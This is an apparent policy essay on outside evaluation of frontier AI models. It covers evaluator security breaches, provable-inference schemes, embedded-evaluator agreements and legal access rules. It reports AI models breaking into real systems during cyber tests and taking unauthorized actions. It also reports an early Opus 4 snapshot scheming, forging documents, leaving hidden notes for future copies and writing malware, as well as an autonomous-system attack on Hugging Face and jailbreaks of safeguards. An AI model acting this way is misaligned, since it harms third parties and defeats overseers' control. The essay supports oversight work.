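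Helpful-only versions raise a different worry, because a malicious evaluator could use one to plan a cyberattack. Labs can vet evaluators, give them accounts that expire, restrict what each account can do and log every request. However, vetting evaluators does not control what the model does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and that a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in the institute's own tests, where the model also ran without those safeguards but testers had deliberately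 given it internet access.

These incidents are good evidence that every additional test site adds risk. They are weaker evidence for keeping such versions in-house, since the three July cases happened in Anthropic's own evaluations. They also have little relevance to snapshots that have been through safety training, or to tests that don't need tools or an internet connection.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March an attacker stole a key to its account for public models and, over three weeks, used up credits worth about $600,000. A researcher had left the key on a personal cloud server with a faulty login. METR was used to heavy traffic, and the developer had donated the credits, so no bill revealed the theft. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's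 public transcript viewer exposed a database that accidentally contained some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

METR did take security precautions. Its February description of them says that staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and that only people working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. These limits on access reduced the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material, but they failed in May, when sensitive data ended up in the wrong database. A lab could reasonably cite these incidents as a reason to trust fewer outsiders. They are also a reason to give outsiders access through an interface instead of handing over the weights, because a lab can revoke a stolen key but can't stop someone from using stolen weights.

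Trade secrets can leak without theft. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and a competitor could copy a method for selecting training data from a good description of it. Confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms help, and METR forbids staff to comment on labs based on non-public information. But evaluators can't forget what they have read, and agreements that protect a lab's secrets can also give the lab power over what evaluators publish, as OpenAI's review rights over METR's post did.

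Outside testing also takes staff time and computing power. Lab staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise, often while colleagues are trying to get the model released. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison, which would reduce negotiation but still take up an employee's time. Serving an old snapshot also ties up expensive chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the open model Llama 3.1 405B takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, or $300,000 at full precision. Storage is much cheaper. The same paper puts the open model DeepSeek v3 at about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A lab could therefore keep the snapshots behind its published findings and load one only when an evaluator has booked time on it. For black-box tests of a snapshot with its safeguards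 intact, staff time and computing costs are probably the strongest remaining objections.

### Proving which snapshot answered

An evaluator with an account on the lab's servers has to trust the lab about which model is answering. Publishing a hash of the snapshot's file in the system card would help a little, because an auditor who later gets the file could confirm that it is the same one. The hash wouldn't help an evaluator who can only use the model through an interface, because they have no file to check.

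Secure hardware can provide evidence about a running system. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a 2025 scheme from Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs in which a chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and another server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic called it a sketch. NVIDIA says the security features in its H100 chips do not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". That gap matters when the company under examination, or its cloud provider, has the machines in its own building.

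Other methods examine a model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC*, for example, records small fingerprints of them as the model generates text, and a second provider can use these to detect a changed model or prompt. That provider needs its own copy of the weights, so the method suits open models better than closed ones.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it can convince a checker that a calculation was correct while revealing nothing about the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching such proofs to a company's test results, so that outsiders could verify the results without seeing the weights. But the proofs were slow, and in March 2026 *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues) still described existing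 systems as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation and proposed a lighter check.

On November 2, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a free prototype that is much faster. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a provider first commits to a model, in effect publishing a fingerprint of its weights that it can't later change. It then sends a proof with each reply that the committed model produced it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters:

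- The commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 chip produces proofs at about 110 tokens (words or word fragments) per second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.
- Proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as simply running the model.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

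That overhead is far too high for every customer's request, but an audit is small. An audit of 100 blackmail runs, at 10,000 tokens each including the prompt, would total one million tokens. One H100 could prove them all in about two and a half hours if the speed held for longer requests and the snapshot were no more demanding than Llama 4 Maverick.

Hiding the weights is essential for a closed model. *Sable* (2026) presents a similar system that does not hide them, and calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve does hide the weights, but it is still a prototype. Its team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security but, as Pogorelec notes, does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

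A proof also ties a reply only to the weights the lab committed to. For a system card, the lab would have to publish a commitment for each snapshot at the time of testing and identify that commitment beside the result. Otherwise, an evaluator could verify every reply and still not know whether the card's figures came from the same model. Even then, the proofs would not show whether the lab had published all its runs or only the 100 that looked best.

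## Who gets access now, and on what terms

Proof of which snapshot produced an answer helps only people to whom the lab has given access. So far, labs have given access to a few nonprofits and government bodies they chose themselves, usually for days or weeks.

### Testing before release

In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. In Apollo's tests, the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware, although Apollo doubted that any of this would have worked in practice.

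Anthropic printed the advice in the Opus 4 system card and released a later version of the model. It attributed most of the behavior to the early snapshot obeying harmful system prompts far too readily, a fault it had since reduced, and to most of Apollo's scenarios including an instruction to pursue a goal at all costs. The explanation is reasonable, and running Apollo's scenarios on both versions would have tested it. Anthropic cited logistics for not doing so and relied on similar scenarios of its own. Readers therefore had an outside result only for the unreleased snapshot and had to take Anthropic's word that the released model was better.

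Other evaluators have complained about time. In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 over a relatively short period with simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to rerun a blackmail scenario 100 times if the lab supplies the prompts, but very little to find a problem that nobody has described yet.

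Some outside reviewers examine a lab's documents more than its models. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Separately, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Invited reviewers can evidently publish unfavorable conclusions. But a reviewer can find gaps in a lab's argument without learning whether the lab's measurements were correct.

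### What the government institutes can check

The US counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both. The US testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public.

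The labs have sometimes given the institutes far more access than an ordinary account provides. In September 2025 both companies described sharing model versions with fewer safeguards and non-public details of their safety filters. The institutes found weaknesses, and the companies fixed them. The public sees only part of this work. The UK institute's trends report of December 2025, for example, pooled results from more than 30 models instead of reporting fully on each.

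For weapons tests, confidential government testing may be the best check available, because government staff can draw on classified knowledge and publishing the test materials could help an attacker. Confidentiality is much less useful for a blackmail rate or a welfare interview, because the prompts are harmless. A second confidential result would reassure readers who trust the government institute that produced it, but other researchers still couldn't check the prompts or the scoring for mistakes. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on the scoring rules. The institutes also depend on the labs' cooperation, and neither government set up its institute to study model welfare.

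### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

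Anthropic was first, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says the company keeps some evidence private because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

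OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that under these principles, labs get time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organizations: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

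| Agreement | What the evaluator can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions but can redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training snapshots, training data, monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
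| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

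Access to snapshots is new and valuable. Apollo has six people and four months, far more than it had for Opus 4.6. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, which nobody could establish from a finished model alone. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

Contact with staff is more limited. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

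Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete public account of such a deal. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception and reward gaming. OpenAI approves each staff member involved, decides on requests for more access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

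Transluce can publish only results from tests of released models. This restriction matters most for checking a system card. If Transluce's staff found that an unreleased model behaved much worse than the one customers got, OpenAI's board committee would learn of it, but the public would not. Apollo's announced terms don't include this restriction, so its reports may better show whether embedded evaluators can publish findings about snapshots.

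### METR's report on Anthropic

METR has already published one assessment from inside a lab. From August 12 to October 29, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

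In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed at the top of the report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

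Readers can still check part of the reasoning. METR published an estimate that a composite of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the benchmark data alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or with a near tripling of the rate. METR also relied on other evidence, and says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, but an outsider can't judge whether it chose the right one.

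*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers lose when a company keeps the fuller version of a report private. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Both versions can be true, but the public one sounds much more definite. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

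METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for redacting this material is serious. A document explaining why a lab's research has sped up could help a rival do the same, and many people who want more openness also want AI development to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular cut served. The same reason would hardly justify redacting the prompt for a blackmail test or transcripts of a model discussing its own welfare.

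### Access or public evidence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Its first reason is that tests of the final snapshot could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may already be in use inside the company before any release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect through a model's interface. Testing is also harder when models recognize tests, as Opus 4.6 did.

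Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Cotra thinks outside investigators should produce and publish evidence, as scientists do. Other labs could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate. Published evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one without anyone noticing.

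The two positions are compatible, since someone needs access before there is evidence to publish. But the November report fell well short of Cotra's standard. She had written that a careful reader of METR's earlier report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as she could. Cotra read the Anthropic report as an outsider and, as she notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), had not seen the unredacted version. She still used the public version to argue that Anthropic had probably crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, so even a heavily redacted report can be useful to critics.

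Other critics doubt the evaluators' independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR funds itself through donations, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose conflicts it cannot remove. Its negative review of Anthropic's February risk report is evidence that the ties have not stopped it from criticizing the company, though one review can't rule out that it has been more lenient in other cases.

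Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, regardless of the integrity of METR's staff.

The main complaint about outside access at OpenAI is its limited scope. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back.

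OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A pilot is a sensible way to start, and the field will learn more from four parallel projects than from one. Still, Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the program and to insist that it falls short of what Altman promised.

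### What remains for academics

None of the organizations in these agreements is a university. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access. Academics could supply both, but the autumn agreements give them no way to apply for a snapshot. The evaluations also cover a narrow range of subjects. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and METR's published work at Anthropic concerns risk. Nobody has announced an embedded evaluation of welfare findings.

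OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that give approved researchers free credits for their standard APIs. The credits help a university group pay for thousands of runs on a released model, but they don't provide access to early snapshots or helpful-only versions. The safe-harbor promises that researchers sought in 2024 wouldn't provide that access either.

An academic could instead give a test to an evaluator who already has access. Transluce may use some of its own evaluations on the models it can reach, so it could perhaps include one that a university group designed. OpenAI's restrictions on publication would still apply, and the academic would have to trust Transluce to run the test properly. Even so, this would be an easy way to have someone who did not design the original test check a snapshot finding.

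### Legal duties

No law in force in the EU or California gives academics a right to a snapshot. The EU comes closest with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they search but find nobody suitable. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the access levels, note that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

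Signatories also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, so academics can apply, but the company decides whom to accept. The access covers released models and their less restricted counterparts, not every training snapshot in a system card.

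Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An academic appointed this way might get deep access, but would work on the Commission's questions and under its confidentiality rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, report how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details, but they must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

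Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As Transformer describes them, the proposals would give the government new powers but would not give academics a separate right.

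EU law on online platforms offers a closer model for academic access. Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher who wants internal data from a very large platform applies to a national regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding and show that the data will be secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

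Such a rule for system cards would take the choice of researcher away from the lab. A lab worried about theft could give the researcher an account on its own servers instead of the weights, and the regulator could judge whether that was enough to check the finding. The comparison is imperfect because a platform can often export a dataset once, whereas a lab has to keep a snapshot running on expensive chips while the researcher works. To work, the rule would therefore have to specify who pays for the computing and how long labs must keep the snapshots.
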